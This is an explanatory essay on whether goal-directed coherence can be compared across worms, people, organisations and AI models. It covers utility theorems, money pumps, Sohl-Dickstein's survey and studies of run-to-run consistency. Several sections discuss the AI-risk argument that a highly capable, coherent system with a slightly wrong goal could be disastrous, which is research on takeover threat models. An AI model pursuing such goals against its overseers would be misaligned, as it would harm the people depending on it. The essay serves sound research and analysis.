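# Can goal-directed coherence be compared across animals, people, organisations and AI models?

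## What goal-directed coherence means and why unlike entities are compared by it

Goal-directed coherence is the degree to which an entity's actions fit together as the pursuit of goals. Biologists, economists, philosophers and AI researchers all apply some version of the idea, variously to animals, people, organisations and computer programs. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked colleagues to rank all four kinds of entity by coherence. Such a ranking makes sense only if "coherence" means roughly the same thing in each case, and a few examples give some reason to doubt that it does.

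*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a microscopic, bacteria-eating roundworm with 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues offered individual worms two species of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, in varying proportions and recorded how much of each they ate. The choices were consistent, as if each worm had a stable ranking of the possible meals. A worm would be incoherent in this setting if its choices contradicted each other.

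A person who resolves every January to stop smoking and is smoking again by February acts against their own earlier plan. In a company, the sales department wins customers by promising delivery in two days, while the warehouse saves money by shipping once a week. Each department may do its own job well, but their policies conflict.

The AI case comes from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked "Who are you? Describe yourself." twenty times. The ordinary model took the same position every time. A copy with extra training on insecure computer code gave five incompatible accounts of itself. The conflict here is between runs that all started from the same point.

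"Incoherent" sounds natural in all of these cases, but the mismatch is between two choices in one, a plan and an act in another, two departments in a third, and two runs in the last. It isn't obvious that an entity with one of these faults must have any of the others.

### Preference and utility

Most attempts to make coherence precise borrow their terms from decision theory, the formal study of choice. A *preference* is an agent's comparative evaluation of two options, as when Ann prefers tea to coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) allows the agent to be an individual or a collective, and nothing in the definition requires a brain. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have mostly not adopted his proposal in full, but it largely explains why unlike entities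 are compared on one scale, since an observer who needs only choices can apply the same test to anything that chooses. Katzen and colleagues could give a worm a test that economists had used on children and adults. As Veit (2024) points out in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, economists and political scientists also often model whole companies and nations as single rational agents.

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, Ann can rank tea, coffee and water, with ties allowed. Someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse has incomplete preferences. Preferences are *transitive* if an agent who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee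 to water, so she prefers tea to water.

A *utility function* u gives each option a number so that Ann prefers A to B if and only if u(A) > u(B). If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. They could also be 30, 7 and 1, because only their order matters at this stage. If Ann also preferred water to tea, she would have no utility function, because water would need a higher number than tea, tea a higher one than coffee, and coffee a higher one than water. A utility function can't represent incomplete preferences either, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which leaves no way to record that Ann cannot compare two options.

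Reason demands the absence of cycles more strongly than it demands a complete ranking. A cycle looks like a mistake to most people, while a gap in the ranking looks more like indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. An entity can therefore lack a utility function without contradicting itself.

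### Four properties under one word

Sohl-Dickstein asked people to rank entities by coherence and phrased the question in three ways, hoping to reduce ambiguity: how well one fixed utility function can explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Read strictly, though, the phrasings describe three different properties, and research on AI models has added a fourth.

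*Single-goal fit* is how well one fixed utility function explains or predicts an entity's behaviour. An observer has to propose a goal, hold it fixed, and see how much of the behaviour it accounts for. For example, the goal of winning the game accounts for nearly everything a chess program does.

*Choice consistency* means that an entity's choices don't contradict each other, whatever it wants. If a shopper takes X when Y is also on the shelf, and later takes Y when X is also there, with nothing else changed, either the shopper values them equally or the choices conflict. An observer can notice this without proposing a goal for the shopper or knowing what X and Y are for.

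*Internal coordination* is how far an entity's parts, or its actions at different times, support one another rather than undo one another's work. The company with the slow warehouse fails at this. I think the smoker does too, if we can treat January and February as parts of a life, but the smoker need not fail on choice consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a conflict between a person's preferences at two moments is no evidence of contradictory preferences at either moment. In January the smoker ranks quitting above smoking, and in February the smoker ranks smoking above quitting, but each ranking is consistent on its own. Comparing a divided person to a divided organisation is an old idea. Plato and Bishop Butler both likened conflicts within a person to conflicts among the citizens of a state.

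*Run-to-run consistency* is the degree to which a system does the same thing each time it repeats a task from the same starting state. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score one version of it for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over tasks. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. This test suits AI models because an experimenter can restore a model to exactly the state it was in before. People and animals can't be reset this way. A worm, for example, is in a slightly different state after it has eaten.

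Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to goals. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then draws one at random. Answers vary even when the random draw is switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The order changes the result because computers round. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

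Graham and colleagues add two more reasons why a model might answer inconsistently without being incoherent. The question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference among the answers but have to choose one. They wrote 175 short, clear questions on which indifference seemed unlikely, and sampled each model twenty times on each question. The standard OpenAI and Anthropic models took the same position in all twenty samples on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. So some of what earlier studies counted as incoherence may have come from the questions they asked.

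### How the four come apart

A broken program that prints "7" whatever anyone types is perfectly consistent from run to run, but it would be odd to say it has a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on this kind of consistency. Its error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a steady mistake, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero, the best possible score.

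A woman who divides her free time among a choir, cycling, French lessons and cooking for friends may never make contradictory choices, yet no simple goal predicts what she will do next Saturday. If her preferences over a short list of options are complete and transitive, some utility function represents them, so in a sense she does maximise something. But a function built from her past choices only restates them as numbers. Single-goal fit is informative when the observer fixes the function beforehand, or when the function is much simpler than the behaviour, because it could then turn out wrong. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of preferences in language models, similarly argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of stated preferences proves little, and that the test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

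Choices can also look inconsistent and still serve a goal well. Suppose an animal's only goal is to gain food as fast as possible. The food in front of it may indicate what will be available later, for instance that one option is about to disappear or that a better one will soon be back. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality cites models in which an animal that uses this information makes non-transitive choices over time and still maximises its food gain. An observer who recorded only which food it took would see a contradiction, because they would be treating two different situations as the same choice.

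Internal coordination can also fail on its own. A company's board may rank investments in the same order every year while its departments keep undermining each other's work.

### Coherence and capability

Capability is what an entity can achieve, while coherence is how consistently it aims at its goals. The behaviour of a thermostat set to 20 degrees fits a single goal almost perfectly, but the thermostat can only switch a heater on and off. A brilliant but scattered person can achieve far more but pursues goals much less consistently.

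An agent's ability and its goal-directedness are hard to separate in practice, because both affect whether it succeeds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that an agent that repeatedly fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to divide capability out. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. In one of their tasks a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower in a simulated world. It can measure each block only roughly, but it may measure as often as it likes, and the average gets better with every try. The experimenters first test how accurately the model estimates the height of one block when that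 is the whole job. From this they simulate how tall a tower it would build if it brought that same skill fully to bear. The score is

(actual result − result of random choice) ÷ (result with full use of ability − result of random choice).

As an invented example, if random choice gives an average tower height of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 18 cm, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, its score is 0.5. A model that measures poorly but uses its full ability scores 1, even though its tower is not the tallest. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The score is a form of single-goal fit in which the experimenter supplies the goal, and it does not measure what a model would pursue if left alone.

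Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the effective capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with 100 units of capability and a fraction of one half (my numbers again) would then get more done than one with 20 units and a fraction of nine tenths, because it applies 50 units rather than 18. So an entity could become more effective even as its coherence fell, and a less coherent system would not necessarily be less dangerous.

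### Three meanings of rationality

Students of animal behaviour met a version of this problem earlier with the word "rational". In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik argued that whether animals are rational has no definite answer, because different fields define the word differently. As Veit restates the distinction, philosophers and psychologists look at the reasoning process and ask whether an agent forms beliefs for appropriate reasons. Economists look at the outcome and ask whether choices are consistent, so that they could maximise expected utility. Biologists ask whether behaviour maximises fitness, or reproductive success.

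None of the three implies another. Katzen and colleagues say directly that their worms' consistent food choices neither presuppose nor establish any reasoning. Consistency does not guarantee fitness either, since an animal that always preferred the poisonous berry to the nourishing one would be consistent but would soon die. Conversely, the forager with non-transitive choices does well biologically but fails the economist's test if it is applied naively. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, conclude from a paper by Kacelnik and two colleagues that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour.

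Careful reasoning can also lead to cyclic preferences. The *Preferences* entry gives the example of a person choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but together they leave her with no best box.

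Kacelnik's categories overlap only partly with the four senses of coherence. Economic rationality is close to choice consistency. Biological rationality is a kind of single-goal fit, with the goal taken in advance from evolutionary theory. Reasoning well has no counterpart, since all four senses concern what an entity or its parts do, not how it thinks. Veit concludes that there is no one true theory of rationality and that the right concept depends on the model's purpose. The same may hold for coherence, though evidence could still show that the four properties tend to rise and fall together.

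### The assumption about advanced AI

The question matters in practice because a common argument about AI risk supposes that a system much more capable than people will pursue some goal single-mindedly, so that even a slight error in the goal could be disastrous. Sohl-Dickstein calls the required property "supercoherence" and doubts that it comes with intelligence. Hägele and colleagues note that the scenario requires systems that "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", and they report that AI models' errors become less consistent as the models reason for longer. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues instead that coherence improves with scale and that developers increasingly train for it directly.

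Coherence would make a system with bad goals more dangerous, but it would also make one with good goals easier to rely on. *Incoherent Values?* argues that trusting any autonomous agent, human or AI, requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent, because an incoherent agent's conduct in one situation is a poor guide to its conduct in the next.

Researchers who disagree about whether capability brings coherence may partly be measuring different properties. Hägele and colleagues measure variation between runs. A main piece of evidence that capability does bring coherence is a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who gave models thousands of choices between two options and found that a utility function fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. Both findings can be right, because a model could rank outcomes in a stable order and still make scattered mistakes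 on hard science questions.

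## The survey that ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models together

Sohl-Dickstein ran his 2023 survey to test his hot mess theory of intelligence, which predicts that more intelligent agents will usually behave less coherently. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans. In his experience, language models' mistakes usually depend on small details, such as the wording of the prompt, and almost never come from pursuing some other clear goal.

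No accepted measure of intelligence or coherence covers both an oak tree and a government, so he asked people for their opinions. He defends this by pointing out that the usual argument about dangerous AI relies on the same vague words. That is a good defence if the aim is to learn what people mean by "coherent", but a weaker one if the aim is to learn how advanced AI will behave.

### How the survey worked

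Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 volunteers whom he knew personally. Each had a PhD or was working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. One volunteer listed AI models, another listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known people, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies, governments and non-profits. Together they named 60 entities, including an ant, an oak tree, the US Congress and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The volunteer who listed people didn't want to name anyone as unusually stupid, so the people on that list ranged only from average to high intelligence.

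Five raters then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the five had also written the list of organisms, so 14 people filled 15 roles. Hägele and colleagues, who republished the survey in 2026 alongside their own experiments on AI models, report 15 subjects. The difference doesn't affect the results, because 11 people did the ranking either way.

The intelligence raters had to judge each entity's capability and ignore, as far as they could, how effectively it uses that capability. The coherence raters answered a single question, phrased in the three ways already described: fit to one fixed utility function, a self-consistent set of goals, and freedom from self-undermining behaviour. For AI models, they had to consider the tasks people use the models for and ignore training. Developers often train a model towards one well-defined objective,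 so a rater who considered training might have called every model coherent.

To keep expectations out of the answers, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each rater, and asked each rater only one of the two questions. He then averaged each entity's positions across the raters.

### What the raters said

Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. This held among living creatures (including people), among organisations and among AI models. Both publications show the pattern in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficients in their text, though Sohl-Dickstein reports that the effect is larger than the standard errors.

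The ratings of humans alone gave the theory little support, according to a commenter who re-examined them on the web forum LessWrong, where the survey also appeared as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. That may be partly because the list had no people of low intelligence, and a relation is hard to see when the ratings cover only half the range of intelligence.

When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the groups together, judged coherence still fell as judged intelligence rose within each group, but the groups differed in how coherent they were at a given intelligence. AI models were judged far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. He suggests that evolution might explain this gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to increase their fitness. The same might be true of organisations, and he proposes checking whether those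 that have survived longer are more coherent at a given level of intelligence. He also wonders whether an organisation's internal rules let many people pursue one goal more coherently than a single person can.

The people who ranked the list by intelligence agreed closely, even between groups, but those who ranked it by coherence disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein measured agreement by the rank correlation between each pair of raters, which is 1 if two people put the list in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders. He writes that the disagreement about coherence "should make us suspicious of exactly what we are measuring".

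### One question or three

The three versions correspond, in order, to single-goal fit, choice consistency and internal coordination, so raters with different versions in mind could rank the same entities differently.

Suppose a hospital treats patients, trains doctors and runs a research laboratory, and its departments cooperate well. A charity only hands out mosquito nets, but its buyers and drivers constantly get in each other's way. Raters who take coherence to mean having a single goal would rank the charity higher, while those who take it to mean not undermining oneself would rank the hospital higher. If half the raters read the question each way, the average is a tie, even though no rater thinks the two are equally coherent.

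Sohl-Dickstein suspects that something like this happened, and he proposes testing it by deliberately varying the definition. For example, three groups of raters could each get a different version of the question. If their rankings were similar, the vagueness of the original question would matter little. If they differed, the six coherence rankings from 2023 would be an average of different properties in unknown proportions.

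None of the three versions refers to what happens when a system repeats a task. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless invert the coherence ranks and label them "error-incoherence", the name of their run-to-run measure for AI models. The raters didn't judge variation between runs, and the measure can't be applied to an oak tree, which can't answer a question with a known solution thirty times. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, calls it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence next to the experiments on models. The survey is separate in that it uses different data, but it can't confirm a finding about variation between runs if its raters were thinking about something else. Hägele and colleagues describe the survey more carefully in their online summary, where they write that experts "subjectively judged" more intelligent AI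 systems to be less coherent.

### Coherent or just simple

Several commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the raters had scored how easy each entity is to describe. One pointed out that a ball rolling down a hill fits a utility function very well, since it minimises its potential energy, though nobody would say the ball is trying hard to get to the bottom.

Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it needs water, but a rat could learn to. By one ordinary standard the rat is more goal-directed, because it can find a new way to get what it needs. But nearly everything the tree does can be described much more briefly than the rat's behaviour, so a rater who judges coherence by simplicity will rank the tree as more coherent.

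Thermostats have the same problem. A thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but if someone puts a hot lamp next to its sensor, it keeps the heating off while the room gets cold. It responds to the temperature of the sensor, which in most homes is enough to keep the room warm. Its behaviour looks goal-directed only in a narrow range of circumstances, and the raters presumably pictured each entity in its usual circumstances.

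People may also judge the same failure differently in simple and complicated entities. Leaving the heating on in January with a window open looks self-defeating when a person does it, but not when a thermostat does, because a thermostat can't close windows. The commenter who gave this example suggests that more intelligent agents have more possible actions to choose from, and so more ways to fall short of their best, which observers see as disarray. The psychologist Keith Stanovich had already argued that simple creatures choose more consistently than people do, and having fewer options would partly explain why.

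Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a related worry that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand fewer of their actions because crows are cleverer. For example, a crow might bury some food, dig it up and bury it again a few metres away. That would look like indecision to anyone who hadn't noticed a second crow watching the first burial. If this happens often, coherence ratings would fall as intelligence rises, even if coherence itself stayed the same.

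One commenter also suggested that intelligent things live in a wider variety of environments, so observers see them do more varied things. Another disagreed, replying that amoebas live almost everywhere people do and in many places people don't, and that ants have spread much further than sloths. The reply seems right about environments, but it doesn't refute the broader point that intelligent things behave in more varied ways, since a person does many more different things than an amoeba does in the same room.

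### How a list of famous organisations can mislead

Another objection from the LessWrong discussion is that people asked to name institutions will mostly think of famous ones, and both intelligence and coherence help an organisation become famous. Selecting organisations this way can create a negative correlation between the two where none exists.

Suppose nine organisations each score 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and 1, 2 or 3 for coherence, with one organisation for each combination. Knowing an organisation's intelligence score then doesn't help you predict its coherence score. Now suppose an organisation becomes famous only if its two scores add up to at least 4.

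| Intelligence | Coherence of all organisations | Average | Coherence of famous organisations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Among all nine organisations, the correlation between intelligence and coherence is 0. Among the six famous ones it is −0.5, because an organisation with little intelligence must be very coherent to become famous, while a highly intelligent one can become famous despite being incoherent. Statisticians call fame a *collider* here because it is a common effect of intelligence and coherence. Two unrelated causes can look related in a sample chosen by their common effect.

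The example shows that the pattern among organisations could have appeared even if the raters had judged every organisation perfectly. It doesn't show that the whole pattern is an illusion, because nobody knows how strongly fame depends on either quality. Drawing companies at random from a public register would remove much of the problem.

The same objection may apply to the lists of people and AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. The commenter who raised it didn't think it applied to animals and plants, which seems right. People think of ants and oak trees because they are common, regardless of how coherent they are.

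### Sorting unlike things into one order

Knowing how to compare two dogs or two banks doesn't tell a rater whether a bank is more intelligent than a dog. At least one rater told Sohl-Dickstein that they had ranked every organisation above every individual human in intelligence, because organisations consist of people and the rater didn't know how else to compare the two.

With only five intelligence raters, one such rule can noticeably move the averages. If that rater put a small charity 5th instead of 30th, the charity's average position would change by five places. But the rule moves all the organisations together and needn't affect their order among themselves, so the slope within each group is more trustworthy than the gaps between groups. One commenter complained that the plots for single groups use only the order within the group, although the raters had sorted all 60 entities at once.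 Using only the order within the group seems better here, because it removes the effect of any rule that moves a whole group up or down.

The raters had similar trouble with fictional characters, whom one volunteer had included in the list of people. Some raters placed them among real people, some gave them the lowest possible intelligence, and others put them near the organisations. Sohl-Dickstein had decided in advance to analyse these characters separately, and he concluded that their rankings were too noisy to interpret.

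The finding about AI models also depends on comparisons of this kind. According to the commenter who re-read the data, only two of the five raters judged GPT-3 more intelligent than an oak tree, and the AI models seemed to rank below everything else on average. So when the survey ranks AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence, it is comparing them with the creatures judged least intelligent, which have the highest coherence rankings. If the raters had placed GPT-3 closer to a crow or a person in intelligence, the gap would have been smaller, because they judged those creatures less coherent than an oak tree.

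Sohl-Dickstein suggests replacing the long list with pairs, such as "Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?", and calculating Elo scores from the answers. In the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, the difference between two scores gives the expected share of wins. Here, a gap of 100 points would mean that about 64% of people pick the higher-scoring entity. Raters could also stick to entities they know about. Pairs would make the scores easier to interpret, but a person asked whether an ostrich or a bank is more coherent would still have to decide what the question means.

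### From opinions to behaviour

As another commenter pointed out, the survey showed only that entities rated as more intelligent tended to be rated as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot experiment with suggestive rather than definitive results, and he stresses that the group was small and had similar backgrounds. Elsewhere in the same post, he goes further and takes the result as evidence that behaviour itself becomes less coherent as entities become smarter. That follows only if the raters' impressions match actual behaviour, and their disagreement about coherence is a reason to doubt that they do.

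He also accepts that the trend might stop at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent entity might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they set up an organisation with a mission. He proposes watching for this in AI, where it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. The AI models on the list all date from 2023 or earlier, so the survey cannot show whether this has happened since.

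In the longest reply on LessWrong, a commenter disputed the conclusion that less coherent AI would be less dangerous, without discussing the data. The commenter imagined amoebas using the same argument, which might reassure them that humans are too incoherent to be a threat. Yet people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about it. Similarly, the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey. The argument is convincing when the difference in power is very large, because a highly capable entity may do harm even if it uses only a small share of its capability coherently. It doesn't settle whether cleverer entities really are less coherent.

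No one seems to have repeated the survey. The closest later study is *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, including an adult human, on agency, capacity for experience, and how far they can act morally or deserve moral concern. At least 90% of the 325 possible pairs differed significantly in agency, so people draw firm distinctions between AI systems, humans and other entities when they rate a quality like agency. But an entity can have a lot of agency and still work against itself, so the study doesn't test the survey's result about coherence.

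### Measuring wasted resources instead

Sohl-Dickstein would prefer to replace opinions with measurements. For living things and organisations, he suggests first identifying a resource that limits them, such as time or food for an animal and money or staff for an organisation. The measure of incoherence is then

(amount spent on activities not directly linked to the goal) ÷ (total amount spent),

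where the goal is survival and reproduction for a living thing, and the mission for an organisation. He notes that this involves many decisions by the experimenter. Should courtship displays count as reproduction? Does play count as learning to survive? What about the time an organisation spends raising money?

The answers can change the result a lot. Suppose a peacock spends six of twelve daylight hours feeding, two watching for predators, three displaying its tail to females and one doing nothing in particular. (These numbers, and those for the charity below, are invented.) The peacock wastes one hour in twelve (8%) if displaying counts as reproduction, and four (33%) if it doesn't.

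The right figure depends on whose goal the analyst chooses to measure. Sohl-Dickstein gives peacock tails as an example of runaway sexual selection, in which a trait helps individuals outcompete their rivals but reduces the fitness of the species as a whole. The display is therefore useful to the peacock but wasteful for peafowl in general. The choice of resource also matters, because growing a long tail takes almost none of the bird's time but uses up food.

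Suppose a charity that hands out mosquito nets spends £10 million a year: £7 million on buying and delivering nets, £2 million on fundraising, £500,000 on rent and accounting, and £500,000 on an awards dinner for its staff. It wastes 30% of its money if only spending on nets counts as useful, but 5% if fundraising, rent and accounting count too.

Under the strict version, a charity can improve its score by becoming less effective. Suppose fundraising brings in £8 million of the charity's £10 million. If the charity stopped fundraising, it could spend almost all of the remaining £2 million on nets and score much better, but it would hand out less than a third as many nets. The lenient version avoids this problem but counts almost anything that a manager can describe as support for the mission. A vague mission also helps a charity's score, because a charity that exists "to bring people together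 against malaria" could count the dinner too.

Sohl-Dickstein hopes that real differences will be large enough to show up whichever way such decisions are made, and he recommends testing whether they do. In this example, the ranking depends on the decisions. If display counts as serving the goal but fundraising and overheads don't, the peacock wastes 8% and the charity 30%, so the peacock is more coherent. With the opposite decisions, the peacock wastes 33% and the charity 5%, so the charity is more coherent.

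Even if everyone agreed on what to count, the measure would miss some kinds of incoherence, such as spending time or money on the goal in a self-defeating way. One LessWrong commenter mentions that a misplaced scent trail can lead an ant to walk in circles. The ant would get a perfect score because it is spending all its time looking for food. A charity would also get a perfect score if it spent every pound on nets but bought a size that its delivery vans couldn't carry. The measure is a version of single-goal fit in which the analyst supplies the goal.

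It may also penalise ability. Suppose one bird needs ten hours to find its food, while a cleverer one finds the same amount in four and plays for the rest of the day. Measured by time, the cleverer bird is less coherent. The analyst could instead measure something that does limit the cleverer bird, such as nesting sites, but the two birds' scores would then be based on different resources, and it would be unclear what comparing them meant.

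For AI models, Sohl-Dickstein instead proposes measuring how much performance within a single type of task changes when the experimenter slightly alters the task or retrains the model from a different random starting point. This is closer to run-to-run consistency than to single-goal fit. He offers no way to convert between this measure of stability and a peacock's score, which would be a share of its day.

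## What utility theorems show about choosers of any kind

Utility theorems seem like a better basis for comparison than wasted time or money, because they deal only with options and preferences among them. If a worm, a firm and a model all met the conditions of one theorem, it would be natural to call them coherent in the same sense.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of water is a lottery, and so is tea for certain. Write X ≻ Y if an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, and X ≿ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts online as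 EJT, lists the theorem's four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

- *Completeness*: for all X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

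Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as for Ann's ranking of drinks, now applied to lotteries. Independence means that if Ann prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water, because the chance of water is the same in both. Continuity means that she would swap a certain coffee for a gamble between tea and water if tea were likely enough, and keep the coffee if water were likely enough. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for a nicer drink violates continuity.

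According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≿ Y ⟺ Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the outcome xᵢ under X and Y. Each sum is a lottery's *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

The sizes of the numbers didn't matter when Ann was only ranking drinks, but they do when she ranks lotteries too. If tea has a utility of 1 and water 0, and Ann is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, then coffee must have a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

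The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, over every possible lottery, including those nobody will ever offer. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that people who call a worm or an AI system coherent are usually describing a pattern in its visible behaviour over time. They need a further argument to draw conclusions about that behaviour from the theorem.

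### Paying to go in circles

The usual argument is that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and £10. It swaps C for B, B for A, and A for C, paying £1 each time, so it has C again but only £7. Two more rounds leave it with C and £1, and a tenth swap leaves it with B and no money, when it could have had B and £9 by stopping after the first swap.

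Philosophers call this a *money pump*. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes someone with circular tastes in pizza toppings who pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a person with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis. Each chooser follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy is better in at least one respect the chooser cares about and worse in none.

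This simple pump works only on a short-sighted trader. Suppose the trader knows from the start that it will get exactly three offers. It can predict that if it holds A, it will pay to swap it for C. Swapping B for A would therefore leave it with C and £7, and it prefers B and £9. So it makes the first swap and then stops, and the pump fails even though the trader's preferences are still circular. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains more elaborate pumps, which should work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

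### Why a rock maximises utility

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the full sequence of events that actually occurred and 0 to every other possible sequence, so whatever the entity did achieved the highest possible utility. In this sense, a rock lying on a hillside maximises utility, and so does a robot that twitches at random. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts accepts the point and concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

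The same trick makes the circular trader consistent. If the outcomes include the act of trading, then "C, after three swaps" is a different outcome from "C, never swapped". Suppose the trader gains 5 points for each swap and loses 1 point for each pound it spends. A full round gains 15 points and loses 3, for a total of 12, while keeping C earns 0. The trader is therefore maximising an ordinary utility function. Similarly, we don't say people have circular preferences when they pay £3 for a carousel ride and get off where they got on, because they wanted the ride.

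Ngo illustrates this with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are places, the traveller has spent $150 to end up where they started. But the traveller may like round trips, which is a consistent preference if outcomes are whole journeys.

The theorem is still true, but it can't be used to distinguish coherent from incoherent behaviour unless someone decides which outcomes count before observing the behaviour. An observer who can redescribe the outcomes afterwards can make any behaviour seem coherent.

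### Who decides which outcomes count

Ngo gives two reasons why an outcome can't be defined as the state of the world at one moment. One is that some sensible goals aren't about any single moment. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, there may be no reliable record of whether anyone read it the year before, so we couldn't tell from the state of the world at that time whether she had succeeded.

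Also, nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller arrives back in San Francisco slightly older and with new memories. Strictly speaking, then, the traveller never faces the same choice twice, and no two choices can contradict each other. In practice, people ignore such details. Most of us would call someone inconsistent if they refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, even though they now remember refusing the first.

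Ngo concludes that an agent can appear coherent only relative to outcomes sorted by features that humans consider important. He would therefore give up on using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of outcome but stood by the overall argument. His conclusion seems too pessimistic, because an observer can have evidence for one way of sorting over another. For example, if sunburn never affects any of the traveller's other choices, the observer has good reason to leave it out when sorting outcomes.

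How much evidence supports a particular description of the options depends on the entity. Katzen and colleagues described their worms' options by the amounts of two kinds of bacteria. The researchers chose that description, but biology supports it, because food affects how many offspring a worm has.

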